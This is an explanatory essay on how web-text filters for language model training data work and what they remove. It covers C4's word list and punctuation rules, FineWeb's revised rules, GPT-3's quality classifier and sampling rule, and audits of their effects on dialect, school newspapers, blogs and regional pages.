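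The list does not include grammatical constructions, so these changes must arise because some constructions tend to appear on the same pages as listed words. Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may therefore affect AAL speakers differently depending on their region or class. Page length could also contribute, because a long page is more likely to contain both a listed word and any given construction. Removing long pages would therefore make every construction rarer among the remaining pages, but length does not explain the change in ranking as easily.

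### The case for keeping a list

The best defence of the list is that it removed text that AAL speakers objected to. When annotators for *Data Caricatures* judged that a text was human-written and had features of AAL, they also rated whether a language model should ever produce it and whether it reinforced stereotypes. Texts they thought a model should never produce, and texts they thought reinforced stereotypes, were both more common in the copy of C4 that wasn't filtered with the list.

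But the annotators still considered 28.9 percent of the texts in the finished corpus inappropriate and 24.5 percent stereotyping. Many of these contained listed words with letters replaced by asterisks, or respellings such as "fuk", which a list of exact words doesn't catch. Dodge and colleagues add that hateful or lewd writing can avoid listed words altogether, for instance through innuendo.

These percentages depend heavily on who did the rating. Cohen's kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping, so annotators agreed about stereotypes no more often than by chance. Each pair of annotators also rated only about 14 texts in common on these questions, too few to measure agreement well. The ratings support the claim that the list removed some objectionable text, but they can't be used to estimate precisely how much.

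Text that a model should not produce may still be useful for training. *Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in White Mainstream English, while other research found that users face barriers when language technology does not understand AAL. A developer could meet both needs by training on AAL and controlling the model's output later. The word list filters text before training, so it removes material the model could use to learn to understand AAL as well as to write it.

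A list is also easy to correct. Anyone can see that "sex" is on it, predict that it will remove medical pages, and delete the word. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless recommend against using blocklists on web text at all, because whether a word is offensive depends on the context and on who is using it. They also argue that removing pages this way will make models work worse for people with minority identities. This seems plausible, but they did not test it by training models on the two copies, and they did not compare the list with a replacement.

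### What the punctuation and length rules do to a forum

C4's punctuation and length rules don't refer to any group or subject. Dodge and colleagues did not measure how these rules affect dialects or types of site, so the claims below about forums are inferences from the rules' wording.

A thread might have twelve one-sentence replies, five ending in a full stop and seven ending in a smiley, a link or no punctuation. The punctuation rule deletes those seven, even if the remaining replies respond to them. The page survives because it still has five sentences. If one more reply had lacked a full stop, the page would have had four, and the length rule would have removed it. A reply that consists only of "Same here." is deleted despite its full stop, because it has only two words. Emami Gohari and colleagues describe C4's minimum as three sentences rather than five, which would save some of these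 threads.

The punctuation rule tends to remove casual writing in any dialect. It would remove a disproportionate share of AAL if AAL on the web appears mainly in casual posts and lyrics, where lines often have no final punctuation. The evidence that it does is limited, because Deas and colleagues could match only 5 percent of the AAL-labelled texts in C4 to a website category. Most of those came from entertainment sites, which include lyrics pages, and many others came from a category that includes social media and forums.

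### Why FineWeb dropped the punctuation rule

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested C4's rules because C4 still did better than the larger FineWeb corpus on some benchmarks, particularly HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description. The study filtered the snapshot from which C4 was made with different combinations of the rules, then trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on about 28 billion tokens of each result.

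The punctuation rule improved the HellaSwag score more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30 percent of the tokens. The other rules the developers tested removed about 7 percent in total, and together they produced a better score than the punctuation rule alone. The developers kept those rules and dropped the punctuation rule because it removed too much data.

To find gentler rules, they then computed more than 50 statistics for two versions of a 2013 snapshot, one of which had trained better models, and looked for values more common in the worse version. This produced 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that most improved benchmark scores. A page fails if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules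 removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

The twelve-reply thread would keep all its replies under the new punctuation rule, because 42 percent of its lines end in punctuation. The short-line rule would still remove the whole page if nine of the replies were as brief as "lol that happened to me too".

FineWeb's developers chose these rules by benchmark scores and by how much data remained. Neither measure would reveal a loss of dialect writing, because *Data Caricatures* points out that such benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAL. Deas and colleagues found that the detector labelled only 0.03 percent of pages in a FineWeb sample as AAL, less than half the share in C4. FineWeb omits the strict punctuation rule, and its developers do not name the word list among the C4 rules they adopted, so dropping these two rules evidently does not guarantee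 more AAL. The corpora also differ in crawl dates and other filters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one rule.

### Word lists since C4

C4's list still matters wherever developers reuse the corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* notes that C4 is often part of the training mix for later models, including the first Llama. The C4 portion of such a mix lacks the pages the list removed, although other web text in the mix may restore some of them.

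For many newer models, outsiders can't tell whether the developers used a word list. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, which also tested C4's list against toxicity classifiers, surveyed 55 technical reports. It found word lists or similar rules in the reports for T5, Falcon and Gemma, and toxicity classifiers in those for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning. For ten other models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, it found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful text. Even reports that mention a strategy can omit details. Gemma's, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality content but gives no list.

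Several open pipelines now check a page's web address instead of searching its text for banned words. FineWeb removes adult sites with an address list, and Olmo 3 also filters by address. Emami Gohari and colleagues started from FineWeb for their 2025 corpus and added no word list. An address list won't remove a health forum because one member swore, but it can remove everything on a listed site, including harmless discussions.

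Word lists were still in use in 2026, in at least one case with a more lenient rule than C4's. Under the half-percent threshold in *From Data to Device*, a 1,000-word page would need at least six listed words to fail, while C4 removed a page for containing just one.

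## The GPT-3 quality classifier and American school newspapers

A year after Google built C4 with fixed rules, OpenAI used a trained model to choose the web pages for its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, states that 41 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl held 45 terabytes of compressed text before filtering and 570 gigabytes afterwards. The developers filtered the crawl because they had found that raw or lightly filtered versions tended to be lower in quality than curated collections.

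### How the classifier scored a page

The classifier was a logistic regression. Its good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Its ordinary examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A program counted the words on each page, and the regression learned a weight for each word. The score of a new page is

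score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. Words that are typical of the reference corpus raise the sum, and words typical of the ordinary crawl lower it. A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a sum of −2.2 gives 0.1. Word order makes no difference, so the classifier could not recognise grammar, let alone check whether a page was accurate.

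### The sampling rule

OpenAI's developers drew a random number for each page instead of using a fixed cutoff, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, with the parameter α set to 9.

The details of the distribution matter here. The developers used a function from NumPy, a software library, and NumPy's documentation explains that its draws start at zero, whereas those of the classical Pareto distribution start at one. With the classical version, every draw would be at least as large as 1 − score, and the filter would keep practically everything. With NumPy's version, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1 / (1 + x)^9. Substituting 1 − score for x gives

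chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)^9

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

A page that scores 0.9 is 16 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.5, and about 140 times as likely as one that scores 0.1. The developers chose α to match the scores the classifier gave to WebText. They also wanted to keep some pages unlike the reference corpus, and the rule gives every page at least a 1 in 512 chance of being kept.

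As with a fixed cutoff, the rule can keep very different shares of pages from two groups with the same average score. It keeps 2.6 percent of a group's pages if all of them score 0.5, but 21 percent if half score 0.1 and half score 0.9.

According to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7 percent of the data. This figure probably comes from comparing the 570 gigabytes left after filtering with the original 45 terabytes, in which case it includes the removal of duplicates. The developers also trained GPT-3 on the reference collections and repeated some of them. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of the filtered crawl. Filtering and training therefore both reduced the share of writing unlike the reference collections.

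### A corpus of student journalism

OpenAI did not release the classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. As good examples, they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a books corpus and an open imitation of WebText. As ordinary examples, they used 240 million words from a 2019 crawl. Their copy, which uses counts of single words and word pairs, correctly classified 91.7 percent of the held-out texts.

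To find out whose writing the quality classifier scores highly, the researchers needed texts of one genre by people in different circumstances, so they chose high school newspapers. They found 2,483 schools whose newspapers used the same website template and downloaded 1.95 million articles. They kept only articles from US high schools published from 2010 to 2019, and dropped photo and video pages and schools with fewer than 100 articles. That left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

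Gururangan and colleagues looked up each school's ZIP code with Google Maps. They used census data to find the median home value and the share of adults with a college degree in that ZIP code, and the share of the county's population living in rural areas. They got the number of students and the type of school from a federal education database. These data describe a school and its surroundings rather than the students who wrote the articles, and one ZIP code can contain schools with very different resources.

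The sample leaves out schools at both extremes. The poorest may have no online newspaper, and the richest may have their own publishing platforms.

### Which schools scored higher

The main analysis is a linear regression that predicts a newspaper's average score from its school's features. It covers 968 schools and excludes those with missing data and those in ZIP codes with median home values of $1 million or more, where the census figures are capped. In the table, a point is 0.01 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and each row holds the other features constant.

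| Difference between schools | Change in average score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| County entirely rural, not entirely urban | −6.9 points | Yes |
| All local adults have degrees, not none | +5.9 points | Yes |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point | Yes |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points | Yes |
| Public, not private | +1.5 points | Yes |
| Twice as many students per teacher | −0.7 points | No |
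| Magnet school | +1.3 points | No |
| Charter school | +3.3 points | No |

Each effect is modest, but they can add up. The regression predicts an average score of roughly 0.36 for a public city school with 2,400 students in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. It predicts roughly 0.22, about 14 points lower, for a public country school with 300 students and the same number of students per teacher, in an entirely rural county where 15 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000.

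If every article scored exactly its newspaper's average, GPT-3's sampling rule would keep about 1.2 percent of the city school's articles and 0.6 percent of the country school's, making a city school article twice as likely to enter the training data. The removal ratio would be only 1.01, because the filter would remove nearly all articles from both schools. The actual keep rates would also depend on how many high-scoring articles each newspaper published, which the regression does not estimate.

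Together, the features explain 14 percent of the variation in newspapers' average scores. Gururangan and colleagues argue that any share is notable because the classifier's only input was the text. That is fair, but the features they measured still leave most of the variation unexplained.

The finding about wealth is less secure than those about local education levels and school size, which were significant in all three versions of the regression. Home values were no longer significant when the researchers added the racial makeup of the student body. When they instead added the county's 2016 Republican vote, neither home values nor rural location was significant, and the vote itself had a strong negative link with scores. The researchers preferred the original regression because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to influence students' writing.

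### Subject and length as rival explanations

The researchers also scored 10,000 opinion pieces and used a topic model to identify their topics. A piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food. Sport scored 25 points higher than food and music 11 points higher, while pieces about Christmas, dresses and school dances scored 6 points lower. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took away 5. These features explained 34 percent of the variation in scores.

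The classifier's scores can differ widely between articles. A news report on Nike's choice of football player Colin Kaepernick for an advertising campaign scored 0.99. An interview with a graduating senior, who recalled a "crazy, obnoxious and silly" English class and advised younger students to drink coffee, scored 0.001.

Subject and length could account for much of the gap between schools. If urban newspapers gave an extra 20 percent of their opinion pages to the election, and rural newspapers gave that space to food, this alone would produce a gap of 0.2 × 35 = 7 points, as large as the difference between an entirely urban and an entirely rural county. Articles 1.7 times as long would have the same effect. A large school with a journalism class might well publish longer articles and more political commentary than a small school with three volunteers.

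The regression on schools does not include subject or length, so it cannot show how much of the gap they explain. This greatly limits what the study can establish about dialect, though the effect on a rural student whose article the filter discards is the same whatever the reason.

### Scores compared with other judgments of quality

Gururangan and colleagues next checked whether the classifier agreed with people's judgments of quality. They scored 9,900 articles from news sites that a fact-checking organisation rated reliable and 7,700 from sites it rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. One article, which alleged that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93.

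They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are had an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.05 for essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a guide. If each essay scored the average for its question, GPT-3's rule would be about 50 times as likely to keep an essay on advertising as one on group travel. The travel essays tended to describe personal experiences, which may have lowered their scores.

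Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction, novels, and a collection of self-published fiction from the web. The classifier's training examples of good text included books, but this evidently did little to raise the scores of poetry and plays.

### Did the study measure dialect?

Other researchers cite the school newspaper study as evidence about dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that quality filters disproportionately classify text in non-standard varieties as low quality, which leads developers to remove it from training data.

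Gururangan and colleagues compared schools by location, size and surroundings. They did not use a dialect detector, look for dialect features in the articles, or ask students which variety they spoke, so the study does not show that the classifier removes more minority-dialect writing. Because they had no access to GPT-3's training data, they measured scores rather than removals.

School newspapers are a poor source of dialect writing. Teachers help shape some of the articles, and students writing for a newspaper usually aim for standard English. A student who speaks African American Language (AAL) at home may well write a match report without using any AAL features.

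The study's closest proxy for dialect is race, which one regression includes. In that regression, a school where every student was Black would score 0.9 points lower than an otherwise similar school with no Black students. The effect for Hispanic students was −2.0 points. Neither effect was significant, but these results do not rule out a classifier bias against AAL, because the articles may contain hardly any AAL.

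The exam essays vary widely in how closely they follow standard grammar, but this made little difference to their classifier scores once the essay question was taken into account. This is only a hint about how the classifier treats dialect, because learners' mistakes are not a dialect, and essays on most of the questions already scored so low that nonstandard grammar could hardly lower their scores further.

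The classifier may still have penalised dialect, since forms such as "finna" are probably rarer in its reference corpus than in the ordinary crawl. Before the study came out, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model, warned that training a classifier on Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit could "erase certain dialects" from the data, but it described this as a risk and reported no test. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* credits the concern about dialect to the Gopher report and describes the school newspaper study separately. *Data Caricatures* later tested the concern far more directly by running classifiers of this type on AAL text.

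Another way to separate style from subject is to rewrite the same page in a different style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. They scored both versions with three newer classifiers that rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and roughly 5 to 7 percent of the pages passed a cutoff of 3 only after the rewrite. So style alone can change whether a page passes, at least with these classifiers. Nobody ran the equivalent test on the school newspapers.

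The newspaper study is better evidence about community content, because student newspapers are written largely by and for members of a school. Their articles scored lower than professional news in every category the researchers compared, and the gap was especially wide for school announcements. Personal and local writing scored lowest, even when it was in standard English.

### What later developers did with the design

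Several developers copied GPT-3's filter with small changes. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open training corpus, reports using an open version of WebText as the only reference corpus and lowering α from 9 to 3. The filter kept 24 percent of pages, where it would have kept 6 percent at the higher value. The developers chose 3 to get the amount of text they needed, not by judging which pages were worth keeping.

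Google trained a similar classifier on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites for a model called GLaM. *GLaM* (2021) explains that Google kept the random sampling to let some lower-scoring pages through and so counter systematic biases in the classifier. How much this helps depends on α, which Google may have set differently for GLaM. At GPT-3's value, the sampling gives little protection to a page that scores 0.1, which has a 1 in 320 chance of getting through.

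Gao tested whether stricter filtering with this design produces better models. He filtered the crawl at six values of α, which discarded between 41 and 93 percent of pages, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of each filtered set. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The share of pages resembling books stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60 percent of the crawl, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to drop earlier.

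Gao's explanation is that the classifier measures resemblance to the reference corpus, which is only a rough proxy for quality. A mild filter mostly removes junk, but a strict one also discards good writing that doesn't resemble the corpus. Gao did not test dialect or forum writing, but there is no obvious reason it would fare better than books.

Other developers used no quality classifiers. Gopher's developers used only simple rules because they feared losing dialects. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose developers, to avoid "undesirable biases", used no machine-learned filter except a language detector. One of the two studies it cites for this decision is the audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. That audit is an odd reason to prefer rules to models, because its results on dialect concern a word list and are evidence that a rule can be biased.

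The Dolma team, which built another open corpus, followed the arguments of the Gopher and Falcon teams and combined rules from Gopher and C4. They then tested the rules on pages that a perplexity filter had ranked by likeness to Wikipedia. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the proportions of high-, medium- and low-ranked pages did not change, which surprised the team. Rules of this kind evidently do not select for Wikipedia-like writing as a model trained on Wikipedia does. The result does not show how the rules affect AAL, since they could remove a great deal of it without changing such broad proportions.

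Developers nevertheless returned to classifiers, often with different reference corpora. Nait Saada and colleagues trace the design from GPT-3 through LLaMA and RedPajama, which used Wikipedia, to DCLM, a 2024 corpus whose reference texts were popular Reddit explanations and answers to instructions. When they trained small models on increasingly strict selections, accuracy on a set of school science questions kept rising with most of the reference corpora they tried, but eventually fell with a corpus of mathematical web pages. Developers who judge a corpus by such benchmarks therefore have a strong reason to use a classifier, even if it removes student newspapers.

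## Ten filters applied to ten million websites

The school newspaper study tested one classifier on one genre. For *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters over the same pages from 10.3 million websites. One was a set of rules and nine were models, so the results allow a direct comparison of the two kinds.

### Websites that describe their owners

The researchers searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for sites with an "about" page, which they identified by words such as "about-me" or "bio" in the web address. They used this page to learn who ran the site. They then ran the filters on a random page from the same site, as a sample of the owner's ordinary writing.

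An algorithm grouped the about pages into 50 topics by vocabulary and labelled each topic with its most typical words, such as "law, legal" or "blog, like". A classifier that looked mainly at pronouns and personal names separated 2.6 million individuals from 7.7 million organisations. A language model trained on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences then identified the roles individuals claimed for themselves, such as "designer" or "mother". It found at least one role on 78 percent of their about pages. The analysis covers the 780 roles that occurred at least 1,000 times.

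Another program matched place names to countries. It assigned a country to 63 percent of the sites. Lucy and colleagues checked 200 "About" pages by hand and found that 91 percent of the country labels were right. Nearly a third of all the sites had a US label.

### The Gopher rules

The rules came from DeepMind's Gopher model. *AboutMe* reports how many pages failed each one.

| Rule | A page fails if | Pages that failed |
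|---|---|---|
| Length | It has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words | 20.1% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines or phrases exceed any of several limits | 13.4% |
| Common words | It contains fewer than two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 9.7% |
| Letters | Fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter | 3.5% |
| Ellipses | More than 30% of its lines end in an ellipsis | 1.1% |
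| Word length | Its average word has fewer than 3 or more than 10 characters | 0.9% |
| Symbols | It has more than one hash symbol, or more than one ellipsis, per ten words | 0.1% |
| Bullet points | More than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point | 0.04% |

These figures add up to 49 percent, but the rules together removed only about 28 percent of the pages because many pages failed more than one rule.

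The repetition rule has the most parts. A page fails if 30 percent of its lines are duplicates, or if duplicate lines hold 20 percent of its characters. It also fails if its most frequent two-word phrase takes up 20 percent of its characters. The limit is 18 percent for a three-word phrase and 16 percent for a four-word one. For longer phrases, the rule counts all the repeated text. The limit is 15 percent for five-word phrases and falls by one point per extra word, to 10 percent for ten-word phrases. A jeweller's page of 350 characters that mentions "sterling silver" six times would fail, because the phrase takes up 90 characters, or 26 percent of the page.

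*AboutMe* did not test Gopher's filter for explicit content. According to *Scaling Language Models*, the developers used Google's SafeSearch instead of a word list because of Dodge and colleagues' findings about such lists. They also considered ranking pages with a language model but decided against it, partly because of the cost and partly because it might introduce unintended bias. To support their quality rules, they reported that small models trained on the filtered text predicted three test collections much better than models trained on the raw text, but none of these tests concerned dialect or community writing.

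### Nine models and their cutoffs

Four of the models were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus, and Lucy and colleagues named each after its corpus. They also tested four language detectors and a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia.

| Filter | Reference corpus or purpose | Earlier use | Earlier setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiWebBooks | Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, books | GPT-3 | Random sampling by score |
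| OpenWeb | Pages linked from Reddit | The Pile | Random sampling by score |
| WikiRefs | Pages that Wikipedia cites | RedPajama | Score of at least 0.25 |
| Wiki | Wikipedia | Part of the mix for GPT-3 and PaLM | Random sampling by score |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Wikipedia | CCNet | Best third or two thirds |
| fastText | Detects English | RefinedWeb | Score of at least 0.65 |
| CLD2 | Detects English | The Pile | Score of at least 0.50 |
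| CLD3 | Detects English | Multilingual C4 | Score of at least 0.70 |
| langdetect | Detects English | C4 | Score of at least 0.99 |

Because developers had used such different settings, Lucy and colleagues set their own cutoffs. For every model except CLD2 and langdetect, they tested a lenient cutoff that removed the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages and a strict one that kept only the highest-scoring 10 percent. Those two detectors gave most pages the same top score, so each had a single cutoff, which removed 5.2 percent of pages for CLD2 and 8.7 percent for langdetect.

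The rules removed 28 percent of the pages at their published thresholds, so removal ratios are a better basis than removal rates for comparing them with the models.

The cutoffs also affect how well the test represents real pipelines. WikiWebBooks, the copy of GPT-3's classifier, gives most pages very low scores. A page at the tenth percentile scores 0.0009, and one at the ninetieth scores only 0.19. GPT-3's sampling rule would give the first page a 1 in 510 chance of being kept and the second a 1 in 206 chance. Most of that filter's selection therefore happens among the top tenth of pages, so the strict test represents it better than the lenient one.

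For CLD2 and CLD3, even the lenient test was stricter than the thresholds earlier developers had used. It removed pages that scored below 0.99 on CLD2 and 0.98 on CLD3, whereas those developers had accepted scores as low as 0.50 and 0.70, respectively.

### Personal blogs

The "blog, like" topic consists of sites whose about pages often use the words "blog", "like" and "love". It holds 1.7 percent of the sites, or about 175,000. Blogs whose about pages focus on cooking or travel probably fall under other topics.

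The Gopher rules removed 19 percent of the pages in this topic, about 0.7 times their overall rate. Of the 50 topics, only "law, legal" fared as well under these rules. At the lenient cutoff, WikiWebBooks and OpenWeb each removed 16 percent and WikiRefs removed 21 percent, or 1.6 to 2.1 times their overall rate. Relative to overall removal rates, three of the four quality classifiers therefore removed more blog pages than the rules did.

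A typical blog post has well over 50 words of ordinary sentences, so it passes rules about length, repetition and common words. A quality classifier scores the post by the words it contains, and words about a toddler's bedtime are rarer in pages that Wikipedia cites than on the web at large.

At the strict cutoff, however, two of the classifiers kept blogs at a higher rate than pages overall. WikiWebBooks kept 16 percent of the "blog, like" pages and OpenWeb kept 18 percent, compared with 10 percent of all pages. The topic's share of the collection rose from 1.7 percent to 2.8 percent with WikiWebBooks and 3.2 percent with OpenWeb. The Gopher rules would raise it only to about 1.9 percent.

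| Filter and cutoff | Blog pages removed | All pages removed | Removal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | 19% | 28% | 0.7 |
| WikiWebBooks, lenient | 16% | 10% | 1.6 |
| WikiWebBooks, strict | 84% | 90% | 0.9 |
| OpenWeb, lenient | 16% | 10% | 1.6 |
| OpenWeb, strict | 82% | 90% | 0.9 |
| WikiRefs, lenient | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |

A topic can be overrepresented at both ends of the scale if its pages vary widely. Some blogs consist of essays on politics or software, similar to the pages Reddit users share, while others are family diaries. The strict cutoff keeps many of the essays, and the lenient one removes many of the diaries.

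A fair comparison would set the classifiers to remove 28 percent of pages, as the rules do, but Lucy and colleagues do not report that cutoff. The ratios for WikiWebBooks and OpenWeb fall from 1.6 to 0.9 between the lenient and strict cutoffs, so at 28 percent they could be above or below 1. WikiRefs is the clearest case of a classifier that disfavours blogs, because blogs were not among the ten topics it kept most often at the strict cutoff.

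At the strict cutoff, WikiWebBooks raised blogs' share of the remaining pages but removed more than four times as many blog pages as the Gopher rules did.

A topic's average score does not determine what share of its pages a filter removes, as the Wiki classifier shows. With other features held constant, "blog, like" had the lowest average score of any topic, about half a standard deviation below art galleries. But it was not among the ten topics that lost the most pages at the lenient cutoff, so its pages must have scored low without falling into the bottom tenth especially often.

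### Topics and roles that lost the most pages

The rules removed the largest shares of pages from shops and image-heavy sites. They removed 47 percent of the pages from fashion sites, 42 percent from furniture and jewellery sites, and 35 percent each from art and photography sites. A third of the fashion pages failed the length rule and a quarter failed the repetition rule. Lucy and colleagues read 20 pages from each of several heavily filtered topics. The low-scoring pages often listed product names or specifications, and the original web pages may have consisted mainly of pictures.

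The next table compares removal ratios at the lenient cutoff. Some entries are upper limits because *AboutMe* lists only the ten most heavily removed topics for each model.

| Topic | Gopher rules | WikiWebBooks | OpenWeb | WikiRefs | Wiki | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, like | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | At most 1.3 | At most 1.2 |
| Service, cleaning | 0.8 | 1.8 | At most 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | At most 1.2 |
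| Fashion, women | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | At most 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Furniture, jewelry | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | At most 1.3 | 2.0 |

The rules kept pages from cleaning and repair firms, much as they kept blogs, but several classifiers removed both. The classifiers therefore gave low scores to everyday subjects that are scarce in their reference corpora, whoever wrote about them, rather than to personal writing in particular. WikiWebBooks, OpenWeb and WikiRefs all gave high scores to news sites, and the Wiki classifier to sites about research, film and music.

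The model-based filters in the table also differ considerably from one another. The Wiki classifier and the perplexity filter were both trained on Wikipedia, but their rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to the fastText language detector's, with a correlation of 0.86. Like the rules, the perplexity filter removed many product listings and relatively few blogs.

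Results for individuals' roles follow the same pattern. The Gopher rules removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages and 38 percent of illustrators', but only 16 percent of counsellors'. Hobbyists' sites are a good example of community content, and WikiRefs removed 25 percent of quilters' pages, 24 percent of crafters' and 19 percent of knitters', compared with 11 percent for individuals in general.

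Parents' sites may be another kind of community writing affected by filtering. Four of the ten roles that the Wiki classifier removed most often were words for a mother ("momma", "mama", "mommy" and "mummy"), and none were words for a father. The classifier removed 18 to 20 percent of the pages in those four roles, compared with 8 percent for all individuals. But fastText kept 29 percent of the "mummy" pages at the strict cutoff, nearly three times its overall rate, so a mother's site could pass one filter in a pipeline and be removed by the next.

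To measure the effect of specialised vocabulary, Lucy and colleagues also compared all pages within each role with those that used more than the average number of words typical of the role. If a filter already gave the role high scores, these pages scored even higher. If it gave the role low scores, they scored about the same or lower. For example, specialised vocabulary raised the scores of software engineers' pages but not those of quilters' pages. CLD2 and langdetect were exceptions because they gave nearly all pages similar scores.

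### Individuals, organisations and prestige

Individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages. The Gopher rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations', and all nine models gave individuals higher scores on average. At the strict cutoff, WikiWebBooks kept 15 percent of individuals' pages and 8 percent of organisations'. The researchers had expected organisations to do better, because organisations can afford editors and quality filters might penalise casual language.

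WikiRefs was a small exception. At the lenient cutoff, it removed 11 percent of individuals' pages and 10 percent of organisations'. It was also the only model for which individuals did not score significantly higher than organisations in most topics.

Part of the explanation is that many organisations in the collection are shops. Even within a topic, though, organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and to contain fewer of the common words that the Gopher rules check for. Individuals' pages failed two of the rules more often than organisations' pages did, the symbol rule almost twice as often (0.20 against 0.11 percent) and the ellipsis rule about 1.4 times as often (1.36 against 0.99 percent). These rules catch hashtags and trailing dots, which are marks of informal writing, but they affect too few pages to change the total much.

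These results count against the idea that filters systematically remove personal writing in favour of corporate prose. They do not show that filters treat all individuals alike, as the figures for quilters and mothers make clear.

Lucy and colleagues also tested whether filters favour high-status occupations by correlating the filters' scores with American survey ratings of prestige and official salary estimates. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

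| Filter | Correlation with prestige | Correlation with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | 0.23* | 0.11 |
| OpenWeb | 0.23* | 0.13 |
| WikiWebBooks | 0.22* | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | 0.22* | 0.21* |
| WikiRefs | 0.17* | 0.11 |
| Gopher rules | 0.11 | 0.21* |

*Statistically significant.

All five model-based quality filters removed fewer pages from people in more prestigious occupations, but the link is weak, with prestige accounting for only 3 to 5 percent of the variation between occupations. Rules can have status effects too. The Gopher rules had no significant link with prestige, but they did have one with salary. This may be because the low-paid occupations whose pages they removed most are visual ones, with little text on their pages.

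### Pages from Asia

The language detectors removed pages from Asia more often than pages from other regions. CLD2, which had the widest gap, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The Gopher rules removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia and 26 percent from Northern Europe, a ratio of 1.2. The CLD2 figure comes from a cutoff of 0.99, so it may not hold at 0.50, the cutoff used for The Pile.

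Subject matter explains some of the gap, since 29 percent of the Eastern Asian sites were in one topic, "quality, equipment", which consists largely of manufacturers and scores badly with most of the filters. But Asian pages still scored lowest of any region on all four detectors when a regression held topic, page length and type of owner constant. The perplexity filter produced a similar gap. The four quality classifiers showed a smaller difference between Asia and Europe, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

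To find the cause, Lucy and colleagues ran the detectors on each paragraph separately. Regions with low scores had more paragraphs that the detectors did not classify as English. Some of these were in English but contained many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the writer had switched languages or provided a translation.

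A language detector usually gives a whole page one score. If a restaurant in Taipei puts its menu online in English and Chinese, the Chinese text lowers the page's English score, and the filter discards both halves. Scoring each paragraph separately would save the English text, but it would not help writers who mix languages within a sentence, as many people in bilingual communities do.

National wealth did not explain the pattern. Three filters seemed to show a weak link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product, but the link disappeared when the researchers left out China. With the other features held constant, all four quality classifiers scored sites from the main English-speaking countries slightly lower than other sites.

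In these regressions, topic, region, length and type of owner together explain only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in the quality filters' scores and 1 to 18 percent for the language detectors. Details of the text that *AboutMe* did not measure mostly determine whether a page is kept.

### Limits of the audit

*AboutMe* does not measure dialect, race or gender. Ziems and colleagues cite it as evidence that quality filters often exclude both communities and topics. The evidence is stronger for topics, because a community appears in the data only if its members share a role, a region or a subject. African American bloggers, for example, cannot be identified as a group.

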